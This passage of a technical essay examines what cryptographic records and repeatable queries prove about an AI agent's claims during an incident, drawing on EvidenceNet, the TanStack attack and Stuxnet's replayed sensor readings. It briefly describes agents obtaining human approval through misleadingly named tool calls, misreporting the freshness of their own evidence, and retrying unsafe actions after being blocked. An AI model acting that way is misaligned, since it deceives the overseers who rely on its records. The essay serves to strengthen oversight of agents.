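When a separate party signs the record, it can be false only if someone other than R fails. This protection disappears if the signer cooperates with R's operator. A dishonest service can sign a receipt for a call that never took place, and the receipt will pass every check.

Figuera's partial remedy is to use several services. A genuine action that involves three services should leave three receipts, so a single receipt looks suspicious. At least one service must issue accurate receipts, because Sello cannot detect receipts that all of them falsify together. The same weakness can arise without collusion if one administrator controls a company's database, checking tool and log.

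Even then, outsiders who kept an earlier copy of the log may be able to show what the colluders originally recorded. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) acknowledge in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that in their own company's system, an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite and re-sign the records. An earlier copy would expose the change but not prevent it. A public log offers similar protection and adds its own timestamp to each entry, so a service cannot backdate one.

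None of this helps if the story was false from the start. The engineer would then need information that neither party controls, such as customers' bank records.

### What each mechanism supports

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out what each way of protecting a record can support. The paper is conceptual and reports no tests. These are the parts of Brömme's table that matter most for an incident:

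| Mechanism | What it supports | What it assumes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record matches the one that someone hashed earlier | The record is still available, and software always converts it to the same bytes before hashing | That the record is true, correct or complete |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | The key belongs to the stated party, who has kept it safe | That the signer was honest, or what the signer intended |
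| External timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | The timestamping service is available, and others can check it | When the record was created, or what caused what |
| Reference to an earlier record | The records have a stated order | Someone controls the numbering, and gaps are visible | That one event caused another, or that nothing else happened in parallel |
| Log entry | The event passed through the logging system | Nothing can bypass the logging system unnoticed | That the log contains every relevant event |

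Suppose the checking tool's report has a valid signature and an external timestamp of 02:16. The engineer can conclude that someone with the tool's key signed it by 02:16 and that nobody has changed it since. But the signature and timestamp would be just as valid if a setup mistake had made the tool read a backup instead of the replica. The reading might also be from before 02:16, because the timestamp gives only the latest time the report could have been created.

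A company can examine many of these assumptions before an incident. For example, it can find out who has access to the signing key and whether agents can bypass the logging system. The engineer then has less to check at 02:16, mainly whether the tool read the right database recently enough.

### Origin and permission

A signature that shows where a record came from does not grant permission, though other signatures do. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a company that uses attestation to control access to its network may want to admit only the laptops it owns, rather than every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. Likewise, a signed report that the replica is intact does not authorize R to switch payments to it.

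*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A sender's signature is evidence of who wrote a message, and a chain of signed delegations is evidence of who authorized an action. The chain does not show that anyone completed the action.

A grant of permission has to be specific. In an example from Ghosh, one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81. The request comes with a signed grant showing that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on that order for one hour. An agent that is allowed to pass a grant on can narrow its terms but never widen them.

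Ghosh also describes a way to misuse a real approval. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so an agent could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a call that only reads a file. If a person approves that call, the agent has a genuine record of approval with a misleading name. The verifier must therefore check what the person actually approved.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a signature can reliably show that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that a human meant to allow the specific command that followed. A manager might sign an instruction to "restore payments" without realizing that R would abandon the primary. More cryptography will not prove what the manager intended. The paper suggests having a person approve consequential actions directly, or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

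Brömme notes that a recorded approval does not show that the approver understood all the consequences. *CATP* (2026) proposes signed authorization receipts that tie each decision to the exact action and to the policy in force at the time. The receipts cannot independently prove that the computer running the system was trustworthy or carried out actions in the recorded order.

The engineer could sign a grant that allows R to switch payments traffic to the replica before 02:40, and cite the checksum report as the reason. A company could also decide in advance that R may switch whenever it has a recent match from the checking tool. The authority would then come from whoever approved that rule, and the signed report would only show that R had met the rule's condition.

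### Valid provenance on harmful software

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 harmful files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. The files carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of where and how a build system produced a piece of software. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, describes how the attackers did it:

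1. They proposed a code change from their own copy of a TanStack project. A misconfigured automatic job ran their code with the real project's permissions.
2. The code placed altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's jobs shared.
3. The official release job loaded those files, which let the attackers' code run inside it. The code took the job's identity token from memory, then used it to obtain valid signatures and publish the packages.

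The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release job, but attackers had taken control of the release process. A user who checked that the signature was valid and came from the expected build system would have accepted the packages.

Several reports said the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project replies that npm, the registry that distributes them, provides only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot tamper with another's cache or reach the signing credentials, and the project argues that this isolation would have prevented the attack. The project has an interest in defending its own levels, but its argument fits the steps above. Birkholz and colleagues expect the same isolation between a target environment and the attesting environment that measures it. Even Level 3 does not show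 that the original source code is harmless.

Other evidence could have revealed the attack. Both release jobs that published harmful packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have exposed the harmful packages within minutes. Where builds are reproducible, rebuilding the packages from source on a separate system would have produced files that differed from the published ones.

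The attack reached two employee devices at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories, some of which held certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. Attackers can use such certificates to pass off malware as a legitimate product, as Stuxnet's makers did with certificates stolen from other companies. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused its certificates, but it replaced them and gave Mac users until June 12 to update their apps.

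## Whether a record is current and can be checked again

A tool with a well-guarded key can sign an accurate report that is out of date by the time anyone acts on it. A record is fresh if it describes the system as it is now. A decider who ignores freshness is vulnerable to replays, in which someone presents an old record as current. Old records can also reach deciders by accident, for example when a tool returns a saved result to avoid repeating a slow calculation.

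In the replica example, the engineer has to keep several times apart:

- 02:00, the moment whose payments the checksum covers
- 02:15, when the checking tool computes the replica's checksum
- 02:16, when the tool signs its report
- 02:20, when R would switch traffic to the replica

The standard tests of freshness mostly concern the time of signing.

### Timestamps, nonces and epochs

Birkholz and colleagues describe three common ways to date a signed record. The simplest is a signed timestamp. The tool puts its clock's time in the report and signs it. The engineer works out the report's age and accepts it if the age is below a chosen limit, say two minutes. R can collect such a report before asking for authority, because the tool needs nothing from the engineer. But the clocks must be trustworthy and roughly agree. If the tool's clock runs ten minutes fast, a report signed at 02:06 carries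 the time 02:16 and looks ten minutes newer than it is. Many of the protected areas that processors set aside for sensitive work have no trustworthy clock.

With a nonce, the random number that the engineer sends as a challenge, only the engineer has to keep time. The engineer records when the number was sent, and the signature on a report containing it cannot be older than that. This requires an extra exchange of messages, and the engineer must keep track of which numbers are outstanding. The method fails if an attacker can predict the number and so obtain a signed report in advance, or if the outage prevents the engineer from reaching the tool.

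The third method uses epoch identifiers. A distributor periodically sends everyone the same new identifier, which starts a new period, or epoch. Each tool includes the latest identifier in its reports, and the engineer compares it with the latest one they have received. Many tools and deciders can share one identifier, so nobody has to challenge each tool separately. *Epoch Markers*, a draft standard by Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), compares the identifiers to the ticks of a clock sent over the internet.

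The ticks reach some machines later than others, so deciders usually accept a few recent identifiers. Accepting only the newest would mean rejecting some good reports. If an attacker holds back new identifiers from the engineer, an old report still appears current. Signatures prevent forged identifiers, and a reliable channel can expose missing or reordered ones, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that neither measure stops an attacker from delaying them.

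### What a nonce proves

A nonce shows that the tool signed the report after the challenge, but not that it measured anything after the challenge. A device might record a value at startup and sign it much later, when a nonce arrives. Likewise, the checking tool could compute the replica's checksum at 02:01 and sign it at 02:16 with the engineer's nonce. The report would pass every check, even if a disk fault had damaged the replica at 02:10.

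The engineer can limit the possible age of the value if the tool also reports how long it waited between measuring and signing:

age of the value ≤ time since the engineer sent the nonce + the tool's reported wait.

If the engineer sent the nonce five seconds ago and the tool reports a wait of 15 minutes, the value is at most 15 minutes and 5 seconds old. The five seconds come from the engineer's own clock, but the engineer has to trust the tool for the 15 minutes.

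It is better to make the tool measure again. Another draft standard, *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), lets a nonce act as a signal to discard saved values and collect new ones. The company can test whether its tools do this before any incident. A new measurement still doesn't help if the source returns false values every time, as Stuxnet's replayed readings show.

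### Changes between the check and the action

A reading can also become stale after the engineer accepts it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this problem in agents, which may read a system's state in one step and act on it in a later step, even though an attacker or another program can change the system in between.

Ordinary automation has the same weakness. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage at one of the company's largest groups of data centers. Several copies of a program applied a series of plans to keep the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. Each copy checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

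One copy passed this check and then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. By then the slow copy's check was stale, and the copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second copy then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service in that region. Customers there could not open new connections to DynamoDB for almost three hours.

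### EvidenceNet

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system that treats old observations more strictly. EvidenceNet decides whether a group of agents has successfully changed a computer network. Each agent can configure and observe only one router, a device that directs traffic, so it can see that its own router accepted a command but not whether the other routers responded as intended. A mistaken declaration of success may lead the company to move traffic or remove a fallback.

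The system starts from a completion contract, a fixed list of the observations needed to show that the change worked. Each item, called an observation atom, specifies which router to query, the exact query, how to interpret the answer, what counts as success and how fresh the answer must be. If two routers should recognize each other as neighbors, the contract contains two atoms, one for each router.

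Agents cannot write or edit the evidence. A trusted program, the broker, records each answer along with its source, the command, the time, a hash of the output and the current epoch. In EvidenceNet, the epoch is a shared counter that advances with each successful configuration command on any router, not with time. Each advance makes all earlier observations stale. If the broker collects six observations in epoch 7 and an agent then changes one router, the counter moves to 8 and the broker must collect all six again.

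Let *D* be the collected evidence and *O* the set of atoms in the contract. EvidenceNet accepts the change as complete, written *A*(*D*), under this rule, where ∧ means "and":

*A*(*D*) = *C* ∧ *X* ∧ *V* ∧ (*B*ₒ ∧ *F*ₒ ∧ *Q*ₒ ∧ *S*ₒ for every atom *o* in *O*).

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| *C* | There is a usable record for every atom, and the verifier has assessed each one |
| *X* | Records agree with one another where the contract requires it |
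| *V* | A language model acting as verifier recommends acceptance |
| *B*ₒ | The record matches the request, router, command and hash that the broker logged |
| *F*ₒ | The record is from the current epoch |
| *Q*ₒ | The answer meets the atom's success condition |
| *S*ₒ | The verifier judges that the record supports the atom |

A single failure blocks acceptance, so the verifier can stop a change that passed the fixed checks but cannot approve one that failed them.

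Zhang and colleagues took the commands that agents had issued in 45 runs and repeated them on fresh copies of the networks. A separate evaluator found that 32 runs had succeeded. A judge that was given only the commands and their immediate results accepted none of the 45, while EvidenceNet, which queried the routers after the changes, accepted exactly the 32 successes. This shows the value of checking the network after changes, though a simpler system that made the same queries might have done as well.

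The next experiment tested the checks of source and freshness. The researchers prepared 27 sets of evidence, or dossiers, whose contents looked satisfactory. Nine contained an observation from the wrong router, nine a substituted record, and nine observations made before a fault. A judge that read only the contents accepted all 27, and the fixed checks rejected all 27. The judge and the checks both accepted nine clean dossiers and rejected nine that contained current observations of the fault.

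In 18 of the 27 cases the network was working, so the judge that read only the records' contents was right about the network but lacked good evidence. In the nine stale cases, it approved a broken network. Rejecting all 27 is worthwhile if a new query takes seconds, but less so if the outage has made the routers unreachable.

The verifier added nothing in that experiment and did badly in another designed to test it. The researchers altered 24 dossiers in ways that were visible in the text but that the fixed checks did not cover. They inserted an outdated snapshot, output from a command outside the contract, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw output. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each assessed every altered dossier three times and accepted it every time. A simple program rejected all 24 and accepted the six clean originals.

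The program's perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers had written it to find those four defects, and newer models may catch more. But the two models agreed with each other and gave the same answers every time, so asking a second model or running the same one again would not have exposed the problem. A company that knows about a defect in advance should write a rule for it.

The collected evidence also helped agents fix mistakes. With repair disabled, all nine runs with a deliberate fault failed. When agents could make one round of repairs, all nine passed, but the agents sent commands to all three routers even though only one was faulty.

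EvidenceNet assumes that its broker and routers report honestly, and it does not detect changes made outside its own controls. It also queries the routers one after another, so the first answer may be out of date by the time the last arrives, and the dossier does not describe the whole network at a single moment.

### Changes that matter

Discarding all evidence after every change is safe but wasteful. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the waste on 16 kinds of database operation, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. Just before each write, another program made a change that either made the write unsafe, such as withdrawing an approval, or was harmless, such as updating an audit field. They compared several checks run at the time of the write.

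| Check at the moment of writing | Unsafe writes, as a share of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% |
| Has the item that the agent read changed? | 0% | 80% |
| Do the listed safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% |

Checking the safety conditions protects only against dangers that someone has listed, although it looks like the best check. The researchers tried five unlisted dangers, and this check missed all of them. The two broader checks caught three of them. All the checks missed a case where a new job had started using a file the agent was about to delete, because the database recorded that use in a separate table.

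How well the check on the item's version worked also depended on who supplied the version number. No unsafe writes got through when the runtime kept the number from the agent's last reading, but they got through in 4.9% of cases when the agents supplied it themselves. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed. Stronger models probably copy numbers more reliably, but there is little reason to let an agent report how fresh its own evidence is.

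Zheng and colleagues also measured how often agents retried an unsafe action after a check had rightly blocked it. Agents retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data, but 1.6% of the time when they were told which condition had failed and its current value.

The engineer could apply this to R by attaching conditions to the grant. At 02:20 the switching tool would check that the primary is still down, that the replica has reported no new errors, and that nobody else has started a repair. A routine log entry from the replica in the meantime would not cancel the grant.

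### Three meanings of "reproducible"

R may describe its evidence as reproducible, but the word can refer to three different exercises.

A reviewer can re-read a saved bundle of inputs, outputs and decisions and repeat the checks on it. *PACE* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' use of tools, requires an exact match when the checks are repeated, using the model's stored outputs instead of running the model again. Repeating the checks can catch an altered file, a wrong sum or a misapplied rule. It cannot reveal that the readings were stale when R collected them, because the bundle contains the same readings.

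A reviewer can check an agent's record by running the agent again, but language models often vary in their output, so *Pollard* (2026) treats a second run on a hosted model as a new experiment, not an exact replay. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. The agent reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. For a trade record with a negative price, it decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one.

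The 84% may overstate the agreement, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the agent's answer. Agreement also depends on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time.

Running R again can expose a diagnosis that depended on luck, but not a mistake that R makes every time. All the agents that Clark and colleagues tested on disk errors blamed the application, so another run would probably have confirmed the wrong cause.

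For a current incident, the most useful check is usually to query the live system again. The engineer can run R's query directly on the replica, which catches a misreported result and reveals changes since R looked. However, a different result does not necessarily mean that R misreported what it found.

### Queries about a stated moment

Suppose R counts the payments made between midnight and 02:14 and finds 4,210. The engineer runs the same query at 02:18 and finds 4,212. R may have reported the wrong number, or the replica may have received two late changes before the primary failed and only just finished applying them. The query selects payments by when customers made them, but it doesn't specify which version of the database to read.

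A point-in-time query fixes both problems. The engineer asks for payments made between midnight and 02:14 according to the database as it stood at 02:16, when R ran its query. Some databases support this directly. For example, Cockroach Labs' *AS OF SYSTEM TIME* documents a clause that makes a query read the database's contents at a stated past time. The database discards old versions after a limited period, and later investigators may then be unable to repeat the query, so R should save the result as well as the query.

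*Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (Rauber and Parsons, 2025) sets out what repeatable queries require. Its recommendations are for research data but fit an incident well. The database should keep old versions and record when each change became visible. It should store the query and the time it ran, return results in a consistent order, and keep a checksum of the result. People should be able to run the query on the old or the current data, and ideally see the differences. In the example, a list of the two extra payments would give the engineer more information than the totals.

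If the engineer repeats the query for 02:16 and still gets 4,212, something is wrong, but R may not be at fault. Someone may have altered the old data, or the two queries may have reached different machines. A checksum can also change because the database returned the same rows in a different order. If the query for 02:16 gives 4,210 and a query on the current data gives 4,212, R reported correctly and the replica has since changed.

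Getting the same answer twice supports R's report but doesn't necessarily show that the replica is accurate. If the replica never received a payment, that payment will be missing from every count. To find it, the engineer needs a second source, such as the card processor.

### What the engineer can check at 02:16

R's checksum report already relies on a point-in-time query, since the tool compares both copies of the payments table as they stood at 02:00. Otherwise a healthy replica that was a few seconds behind the primary would fail the test.

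Percona's *pt-table-checksum*, a tool for MySQL databases, runs a checksum query on the primary and sends the same query to the replica in the normal stream of changes. Each machine therefore runs the query after the same earlier changes, even if the replica does so later. The tool divides large tables into chunks that take about half a second each, so its report covers a period of time, not one moment. It may skip chunks that it cannot check safely, so the engineer should look for skipped chunks as well as differences. Its default checksum is simple, and two different chunks can occasionally produce the same value.

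This method needs a working primary, so the engineer cannot use it after 02:14. If the replica keeps old versions, the engineer can still send a nonce and have the checking tool recompute the replica's checksum for 02:00. Provided the nonce triggers a new measurement, a match would show that the tool did not reuse an earlier result and that the replica still has the payments it should have had at 02:00.

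A nonce cannot extend the comparison past 02:00, because the primary stored no later checksum. For the next fourteen minutes, the engineer has to rely on the replica's log, which ends at 02:13, and on the card processor's figures. If the primary had stored a checksum every minute, the gap would be about one minute, but the database would have had more work to do during normal operation.

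## What Stuxnet's replayed readings show about signed data

The checks on the replica all assume that the checking tool can read the replica's real contents. The makers of the Stuxnet malware exploited a similar assumption at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They designed it to take over the industrial computers that ran the plant's machines and damage the machines while the readings stayed normal. Natanz does not appear to have used signed readings, so the case is not direct evidence of how signatures would have performed. But analysts have worked out where the false values entered the system, so we can infer what a signature at each point would have proved.

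### How a pressure reading reached the control room

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. Natanz connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and divided each cascade into 15 stages. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the plant's model, the IR-1, as an obsolete design that Iran never managed to run reliably. To keep the plant running despite failures, a protection system closed off any centrifuge that began to vibrate. If it closed off several in one stage, however, the gas pressure rose in the others, which could tolerate very little pressure. Each stage therefore had a valve to release excess gas.

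A pressure reading passed through four devices:

1. A sensor turned the gas pressure into an electrical signal.
2. A pressure controller, a small unit that served one stage, converted the signal into a pressure figure. If the figure exceeded a limit, it had the release valve opened.
3. The main controller, an industrial computer, ran the protection program. It handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.
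4. Screens in the control room displayed the figures to the operators.

### Twenty-one seconds in a loop

The earliest known version of Stuxnet ran on the main controller. It placed itself between the controller's legitimate program and the signals going in and out. Most of the time it passed the signals along unchanged, so the plant ran as usual.

Before an attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of incoming readings. It then trapped gas in the cascade, and as the pressure rose it fed the recording to the legitimate program in a loop. The program kept running and found nothing wrong. A command from the program would have had no effect anyway, because Stuxnet also controlled the outgoing signals. The same 21 seconds reached the control-room screens and any software alarms.

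*Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, reports that the same recording consisted of 21 snapshots taken one second apart. Its account of how the attack moved the valves differs somewhat from Langner's, but the two accounts agree on what the operators would have seen.

The accounts also differ on the pressure controllers. These units read the sensors themselves and could have released the gas even if the main controller's program had false readings. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet prevented this by changing their calibration, the setting that converts a sensor's electrical signal into a pressure figure. A pressure controller with the wrong calibration would treat any signal as normal and leave its valve shut. McDonald and colleagues describe Stuxnet storing pressure values and replaying them, and do not mention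 recalibration. The difference matters a good deal for signatures because a replayed figure was correct when it was first recorded, while a miscalibrated controller produces new figures that are wrong.

### The replay and the speed attack

Many accounts link the replay to the wrong attack. In 2012 officials told *The New York Times* that the code recorded normal operations for weeks, then sent signals to the control room during the attack indicating that all was well. The extracts that D'Ascanio (2015) reprints for law students in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* place this alongside centrifuges "spinning out of control". Langner calls linking the two the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

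Stuxnet replayed sensor signals in its overpressure attack. A later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges through a different, smaller controller. It suspended the legitimate program for up to 50 minutes at a time instead of giving it false readings. Any display of rotor speed would have taken its figures from the controller's memory, which the legitimate program normally kept up to date. While the program was suspended, the memory still held the speeds from before the attack. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so an unchanging figure would have looked right.

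Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, from February 2011, gives a different explanation, in which Stuxnet recorded earlier speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner's explanation concerns the controller, and Symantec's concerns the Windows computer that reads from it, so both mechanisms may have existed. Either one would have put a normal speed on the screen. It is unclear whether Natanz used that monitoring software, since Langner could not find it in any footage of the control rooms.

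An AI agent will probably encounter frozen values more often than replayed recordings. A replay requires an attacker, but a figure on a dashboard can freeze because the program that updates it has crashed.

### What happened at Natanz

The code shows what Stuxnet would do on the right equipment, but not how often it did so. Langner (2011) wrote that he did not know whether the overpressure code had ever run at Natanz. At that time analysts had only the later versions, in which Symantec judged that code unfinished and inactive. The early version contained a complete copy, which established what the code was for but not whether it had worked. McDonald and colleagues call its success unclear and suggest that the change of strategy means it did not fully achieve its makers' goals.

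The best evidence of damage comes from international inspectors' reports. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used them to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak, and officials close to the inspectors said up to 10% might fail in a normal year. So the plant seems to have lost more than a normal year's worth within a few months. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation, and a batch of badly made centrifuges was another possibility.

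The officials in the *Times* report also spoke of nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but they placed the loss in the summer of 2010, a few weeks after Stuxnet became public. According to the inspectors' counts, it happened at least several months earlier. Iran's president acknowledged problems with only "a limited number" of centrifuges. Three years after the discovery, Langner still thought the plant's troubles in 2009 could have had another cause, because nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected.

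### A signature at each point

Suppose every device in the chain had its own signing key, and an operator could verify the signatures on a separate, clean computer. If the pressure in a cascade were dangerously high but the operator received a normal reading, would that false reading carry a valid signature?

Whether signatures would expose Stuxnet's replayed readings depends on which device signs them and on whether the operator sends a nonce, a random number that stops an old signature from passing as new. We assume that Stuxnet controls the main controller and can save, resend or block anything that passes through it, but has not stolen the other devices' keys. We also assume that a device that receives a nonce takes a new reading before signing.

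The operator's display signs what it shows. It received a false figure from the main controller, so it signs that figure, and adding a nonce doesn't change that. The signature might still help a later investigation, because it would prove what the operators saw.

If the main controller signs the data, its legitimate program signs the readings it receives, which come from Stuxnet's recording. If the operator sends a nonce, the program attaches it to a value from before the attack and signs both. Keeping the key in a protected chip would stop Stuxnet from stealing it, but the chip would still sign whatever the controller sent it.

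If the pressure controller's calibration is intact, it signs the true, high reading, and Stuxnet cannot change that reading without invalidating the signature. Stuxnet can still save signed readings from the 21 normal seconds and send those instead, unless the check requires a nonce. In that case the old readings fail the check, and Stuxnet has to let the true reading through or block it.

If Langner is right about the recalibration, the result is worse because even a nonce would not expose the error. The pressure controller takes a new reading, converts it wrongly, and signs the number it obtained. Nobody alters or replays that number afterward, so the signature is valid.

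If the raw sensor signs its electrical signal before anything converts it, Stuxnet can still resend old readings when there is no nonce. With a nonce, the operator receives the true signal even if Stuxnet has recalibrated the pressure controller. The operator then has to convert the signal into a pressure, using calibration figures stored where Stuxnet cannot change them. A faulty sensor would sign a wrong signal.

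A separate gauge measures the gas independently and has its own line to the operator's clean computer. Stuxnet, as built, could not have falsified its reading. The separate line provides most of the protection, and the signature only stops someone from impersonating the gauge. If the line ran through the main controller, the gauge would be no safer than the raw sensor.

| Signature placed at | Valid signature on a false reading, without a nonce? | With a nonce? | What the signature proves |
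|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's display | Yes | Yes | The screen showed this figure |
| Main controller | Yes | Yes | The controller's program received this figure |
| Pressure controller, calibration intact | Yes, on an old reading | No | The unit measured this pressure |
| Pressure controller, recalibrated | Yes | Yes | The unit calculated this figure from the sensor's signal |
| Raw sensor | Yes, on an old reading | No | The sensor produced this signal |
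| Separate gauge with its own line | No | No | The gauge measured this pressure |

A signature protects a reading only after it is signed. The nonce helps in just two rows, where the signing device still measures correctly and the reading is falsified later in the chain. This is a reason to sign as close to the gas as possible, but doing so means installing, guarding and replacing more keys. By Langner's count each cascade had 21 pressure controllers, so six cascades would need 126 keys where the main controller needs one.

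The verification also has to happen outside the main controller. The legitimate program could not have checked the signatures, because Stuxnet controlled what the program received and whether its commands had any effect. Even if an operator had learned the true pressure from a signed sensor, commands sent through the main controller would probably have failed, and someone might have had to stop the gas by hand.

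If Stuxnet blocked the signed readings, the operator would see a gap. The gap helps only if the operator treats it as an alarm, which is harder in a plant where equipment often fails.

During the speed attack, the legitimate program was suspended and could not have answered a nonce. If that program had done the signing, the operator would have noticed the missing reply within seconds. But if a separate communications program had signed whatever was in the controller's memory, it would have signed the frozen speed reading with a fresh nonce.

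#### Why rare tampering matters

The rule that compared R's word with a checksum also shows how much a normal reading is worth. What matters most is *f*, the probability of getting a normal reading when the pressure is in fact too high. Suppose that ordinary faults hide high pressure 2% of the time. Suppose also that one overpressure event in ten is the work of an attacker who always replaces the reading. Then

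*f* = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118.

The chance of a falsely normal reading is almost six times what it would be without attackers. Attacks may be extremely rare across all the hours a plant runs, but they can still account for many of the hours when the pressure is too high, because the attacker causes the high pressure as well as the false reading. Once an attacker controls the reading completely, it is normal whatever the pressure, so the operator learns no more from it than from an unverifiable claim.

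#### The same positions in a software incident

An AI agent that monitored the cascades through the main controller would have received the same replayed readings as the operators. It could have honestly reported normal pressure, with genuine receipts, when the actual pressure was abnormal.

In the replica example, the checking tool may query the replica's database software for the payments table. If that software is faulty or compromised, it is like the main controller, and the tool will sign whatever the software returns. Reading the files directly from the disk is closer to reading the raw sensor. The card processor is like the separate gauge because its figures reach the engineer without going through the replica.

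All of these results assume that the attackers would not have adapted to signatures, which makes signatures look more effective. Stuxnet's makers knew the plant in great detail, and Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. They would probably have responded to signed sensor readings by trying to corrupt the sensors or steal the keys. Signatures would still have made the attack harder and more expensive to hide, and might have put hiding it beyond a less capable attacker.

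### Drivers signed with stolen certificates

Stuxnet's makers did defeat one signature system. Newer versions of Windows could reject drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware, unless a recognized company had signed them. Windows identified the company by its certificate, a trusted authority's statement that a certain public key belongs to that company. The attackers obtained the means to sign as two real companies, so Windows accepted their drivers as genuine.

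Symantec's dossier gives the dates:

| Date in 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 25 | The attackers sign a driver with a certificate belonging to Realtek Semiconductor |
| June 17 | VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reports the malware |
| July 16 | Verisign, the authority that vouched for the certificate, revokes it |
| July 17 | The security company ESET identifies another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate belonging to JMicron Technology |
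| July 22 | Verisign revokes the JMicron certificate |

The Realtek certificate remained valid for almost six months after the attackers used it, including 29 days after the first public report. Revoking a certificate tells others to stop trusting it, but someone has to discover the theft first. Revoking this one still left the attackers with a second stolen certificate, which turned up a day later.

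Nobody has established how they got the keys. Symantec speculates that someone may have entered the two companies' premises, which were close together.

The stolen certificates helped Stuxnet get onto Windows computers, but they played no part in the replay of pressure readings, which happened elsewhere. According to Langner, the certificates appeared only in the later version, and Symantec's earliest sample of that version, from June 2009, had no signed drivers.

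The theft adds a case that the placement table leaves out. An attacker who steals the raw sensor's key can put a valid signature on a false reading, even with a new nonce. The operator's computer should therefore check the list of revoked keys. It may not be able to reach that list during an outage, and even an up-to-date list omits keys whose theft nobody has noticed.

### A false copy of the controller's program

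A suspicious engineer at Natanz could have inspected the program on the controller. Engineers did this from a Windows computer with software from Siemens, the controllers' maker. The software requested the program from the controller, and the engineer compared what the controller sent with what should have been there.

Stuxnet had replaced the software component that carried these requests. According to Symantec, when an engineer asked for a part of the program that Stuxnet had altered, the component removed the malicious instructions and displayed a clean copy. It also left Stuxnet's additions out of any list of the controller's contents. If the engineer wrote a fresh copy of an altered part to the controller, the component infected it on the way. The early version intercepted the same reading function, so the overpressure attack had this protection too.

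The engineer would therefore have received the same false, reassuring answer each time he or she repeated the query, and so would a colleague using another infected computer.

Symantec notes that the alterations were easy to recognize from a clean computer, which showed the controller's actual contents. An engineer who suspected the usual laptop could have borrowed one that had never connected to the plant.

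A signature might also have worked here, because this falsification took place between the controller and the engineer. A protected part of the controller, which Stuxnet could not alter, could have hashed the installed program and signed the hash together with the engineer's nonce. The infected laptop could still have displayed a clean program, but the signed hash would not have matched it. The engineer would have needed to verify the hash on an uninfected machine, because Stuxnet could have falsified the result on the laptop.

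SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a malware framework, with main components dating from 2005, that went further in defeating repeated checks. The malware altered programs for high-precision calculation, such as simulations of crashes and building structures, so that they gave slightly wrong results. It also spread to other computers at the site, apparently so that a researcher who reran a calculation on another one would get the same wrong answer.

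SentinelLABS concludes that checking the calculation on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage. A nearby computer on the same network, with the same weak defenses, might not have been separate enough. SentinelLABS inferred the sabotage's purpose from the code and has not identified every program the code targeted, so nobody knows how often the sabotage worked.

A query that anyone can run is therefore most useful to the on-call engineer when someone runs it by a different route from R's. R and the engineer may both query the replica through the same company dashboard. If the dashboard shows old saved results or connects to the wrong machine, the engineer will wrongly confirm R's result. Logging in to the replica directly, from a computer that R has not used, would be a better test.

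### What could have shown the truth

The most obvious sign was that centrifuges were breaking. In an interview that the Belfer Center quotes, David Sanger, the journalist who wrote the *Times* report, said that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing. Nobody needed to falsify the failures, because IR-1 centrifuges had always broken and the failures did not point to a cause. The control-room screens marked each closed-off centrifuge with a grey dot, and an official press photograph from 2008 shows two of these dots.

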